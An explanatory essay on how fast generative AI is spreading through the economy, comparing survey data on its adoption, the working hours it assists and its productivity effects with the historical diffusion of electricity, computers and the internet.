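In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the adoption lags of 15 technologies in countries around the world, meaning the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version they published in 2010. They inferred adoption dates from how use grew afterward. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then level off, so a country where growth is slowing sharply probably adopted the technology recently.

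| Technology | Invention | Average lag | Lag in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 25 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 years | 2 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 20 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 15 years |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years | 8 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 5 years |

On average, a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. Part of this trend comes from the method. The data end in 2003, and the analysis includes only countries with more than ten years of figures, so the internet could hardly show a lag much above ten years. Individual estimates can also be badly wrong. The figures imply that Britain took 106 years to adopt passenger railways, although its first major line opened in 1830.

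*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks and 56 for solar power, longer than electricity's 49, so newer technologies do not always arrive sooner. Phone companies could add 4G to their existing networks, while solar panels were too expensive for most uses until decades after their invention.

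AI arrived very quickly by this standard, since ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users worldwide by December 2024. But a website can reach a country in a day, and its arrival there doesn't show how many people use it or what they use it for.

### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, made a closer comparison of adoption speed. In 1984 the US government asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. In 2024 Bick and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people almost the same question about generative AI. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

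| Share of Americans aged 18–64 | Generative AI after 2 years | Personal computer after 3 years | Internet after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 39% | 20% | 20% |
| Use at work (workers only) | 27% | 25% | No separate figure |
| Use outside work | 34% | 5% | No separate figure |

AI's lead came almost entirely from use outside work. The version published in 2026 raises the overall figure for late 2024 to 45 percent and finds that AI also spread faster at work than the personal computer did.

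The survey has continued every quarter. Overall adoption of generative AI rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*), and adoption for work rose from 33.3 to 45.2 percent (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The internet took about seven years to reach 60 percent of Americans.

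These figures favor AI partly because it is easier to try. A family or employer had to buy a computer, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that equal adoption rates do not imply equal benefits. The comparison also depends on the starting dates. Personal computers were on sale by 1977, and counting from then would make their adoption look slower. AI adoption would also look slower if the count began when banks and search engines were using machine learning, long before ChatGPT.

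Surveys also differ on the recent trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys of AI use at work. Two, by Bick and colleagues and by the polling firm Gallup, show the share of workers using AI still rising towards half, while the third shows a decline.

### Many users, few hours

Nearly 90 percent of people who use AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Since 62 percent of working-age Americans use AI, only about 15 percent of all working-age Americans use it daily.

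The share of working hours that involve AI gives a better idea of how deeply it is used. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on a survey by Bick and colleagues, reports that AI assisted with 4.1 percent of American working hours in 2024 and 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Nobody collected such figures for early computers, but electric motors offer a rough comparison. They took 16 years to supply 5 percent of the power in American factories, so AI got through the earliest stage of adoption much faster.

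On the figures so far, AI could go on to spread either faster or slower than electricity did. The share of assisted hours will take about 35 years to reach half if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but a little over eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Electric motors took 20 years, between those two estimates, to go from 5 percent of factory power to just over half.

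Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), also by Bick and colleagues, calls adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they did with AI. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it exceeded half in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and it never exceeded 70 percent.

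AI's abilities explain only part of why some occupations use it more than others. One forecast based on job tasks implied that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 percent did, perhaps because they handle private records. Half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, about double the predicted share. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks than newer users did, which Bick and colleagues take as a sign that others will use it for more tasks as they gain experience. The difference could also arise because people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it.

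Workers said that AI saved 2.2 percent of all working hours by mid-2026, up from 1.6 percent in 2024. Bick and colleagues had earlier estimated that saving 1.4 percent of hours could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. By the same ratio, saving 2.2 percent would raise it by about 1.7 percent, or half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT appeared. Steam never added that much to British growth in a year, and computers added only a little more in the 1970s and 1980s.

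That would be a remarkably quick gain, but the estimate relies on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and it assumes that they spent the time they saved on more work. Time savings also add to growth only while they are increasing, and the increase since 2024 would add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

### What firms report

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from under a fifth to more than two thirds. The US Census Bureau's survey gives the lowest figures. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks when the bureau first asked in September 2023, and about 10 percent by late 2025. The bureau then broadened its question from producing goods and services to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent. Use has kept growing under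 the new wording, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 40.7 percent, as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census estimate that 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025 with Bick and colleagues' figure of 41 percent of workers. A third survey, of senior executives, implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. TechInformed's report on the note gives several reasons for the gap, including differences in what each survey counts.

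The share of firms that adopt AI can differ greatly from the share of workers those firms employ. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 10 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones adopt AI, only 18 percent of firms have adopted it, but they employ 74 percent of all workers, and most of those workers may never use it.

No survey counts the firms that have reorganised around AI as factories did around electric motors. The closest substitute is what firms report about AI's effects. In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier, 94.6 percent had reported no change. Small and large firms gave similar answers, and at least 92 percent reported no change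 in every sector except information.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms had adopted AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent.

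Firms also expect little further adoption. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 expected only a net 4 percent of firms to start using AI within three years.

These forecasts deserve limited trust. Firms misjudged the telephone and the computer, and an executive who uses AI for an hour or two a week may not know what it can do. The reports of past results are stronger evidence, and they show that buying AI tools alone has rarely produced gains large enough for managers to notice.

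### AI in the national figures

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's clearest effects on the American economy as a whole are in investment and prices. Companies are spending heavily on data centres and the chips inside them, and this demand has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation.

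AI's effects on productivity appear small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. The effects on jobs also look small and mixed, with some evidence of changes for people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless consider AI a general-purpose technology and expect it to have large, lasting effects on productivity.

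Studies of individual industries are more favourable. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They could not show that AI was the cause, since successful industries may adopt new tools sooner. They found no clear link with employment. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, also found that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about timing.

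The investment bank Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The two findings are compatible. If a use that accounts for 2 percent of all work becomes 30 percent more productive, the whole economy gains only about 0.6 percent, which is easy to miss among other causes of growth.

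The evidence on jobs is weaker still. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes it as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that firms in a regional survey were using AI to produce more with their existing staff.

AI has had small effects in less than four years, but that is not slow by historical standards. Computers made their largest contribution to American growth 15 to 20 years after the IBM PC, and electric motors took about 40 years to bring a surge in factory productivity. Firms may also be investing in new procedures that the statistics miss, as in the productivity J-curve, though that would not guarantee later gains.

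### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should expect such slowness. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. A model can improve in months, but people and organisations need much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

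The evidence so far fits their argument fairly well. AI has improved greatly since 2022, while the share of hours assisted by AI has risen by little more than one percentage point a year. But their argument holds only if the obstacles persist even as AI gets better at overcoming them, and a few years of data cannot show that.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, doubts that AI will match even the boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when American output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year. A spreadsheet does not invent arithmetic, but a language model can produce a convincing answer that is false. Someone who is responsible for the result has to check it, and needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this cost the "verification tax":

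net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking it

Suppose AI saves 9 hours on a report that used to take 10. If checking the report takes 3 hours, the net saving is 6. If the checker has to reconstruct all the reasoning, which takes 9 hours, there is no net saving. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support workers about 14 percent more productive, with the largest gains for novices. In another trial, experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its work. They used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

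Better AI could also shrink the verification tax suddenly. Suppose checking a document costs $300 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs $10,000. If 1 document in 20 contains an error, checking prevents an average loss of $500 and is worth the price. If only 1 in 100 does, the average loss is $100, and a firm saves money by not checking. Improvements in accuracy would therefore bring little benefit until errors became rare enough to make checking not worthwhile. For some work, though, an error costs far more, or the law requires a check. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text AI drafted.

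The economist Diane Coyle raises a different objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Most research is about how far AI could raise productivity, and little of it is about what the extra productivity would be for. Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, so AI's contribution depends on how much people value what it discovers or produces. A successful technology becomes cheap and makes up a smaller share of the economy. Electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, though the country could not do without either. Coyle expects value to shift towards human relationships and authenticity.

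This is a good reason not to judge AI by the size of the AI industry. AI's effects could still be large, since cheap electricity transformed daily life while making up a small share of spending. Coyle's prediction also depends on people continuing to want things that machines cannot supply. The growth models produce different results because of the same uncertainty about bottleneck tasks.

### Why AI might spread faster from here

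People who expect faster change point out that AI runs on computers and phones that people already have, so users don't need new buildings, and that a company can give all its users a better model overnight. The short lags for mobile networks suggest that this is a real advantage. Users avoid buying new equipment, but they still have to redesign their work, and suppliers still have to build data centres.

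Unlike an electric motor, which could not rearrange a factory, AI can help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or teach employees how to use it. This could help a great deal if inexperience is one of the main obstacles, as Bick and colleagues' survey suggests. It would help less where managers disagree about who should do what, or where a regulator has to approve the change.

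Firms might not need to reorganise to benefit from AI if it could do a worker's whole job. Factories that changed only their source of power saved little because energy was a small part of their costs. Labour is a large expense in most businesses, so an AI system that could take instructions, attend meetings and finish the work as an employee does would save a lot of money even if the firm changed nothing else.

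This is the strongest reason to think electricity could be a poor guide, but it applies to AI that can do entire jobs. At present most people use AI for parts of their work, and its judgement on long projects still lags behind its technical skill. Until that changes, firms have to decide which tasks to hand over to AI and who will check the results, which is the kind of reorganisation that took factories so long.

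### Which observations would favour each side?

A Federal Reserve note (2026) proposes indicators for telling whether AI's effects are still mostly an investment boom or have begun to transform jobs and productivity. It finds that financial markets have responded strongly to AI news, while national output and jobs data show limited signs of a broad transformation. The following observations would help distinguish between the two views of AI's future.

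| What to watch | Would favour slow, normal diffusion | Would favour faster change |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours that AI assists | The share rises by one or two percentage points a year | The share keeps growing by a quarter or more each year |
| Checking | People spend as much time checking as before, even as models improve | Checking time falls, including in law and medicine |
| Productivity within firms | Gains appear mainly after years of reorganisation | Gains appear within a year or two, even in firms that changed little else |
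| Jobs | Duties change, but most occupations remain | Firms produce more with far fewer people across whole occupations |

Changes in hours and checking should show up first. Economy-wide productivity will take longer to settle the question, because a weak figure in 2027 or 2028 could mean either that the technology is disappointing or that its users are still reorganising. Growth from building data centres would not support either side, since the construction counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later uses the computers productively.
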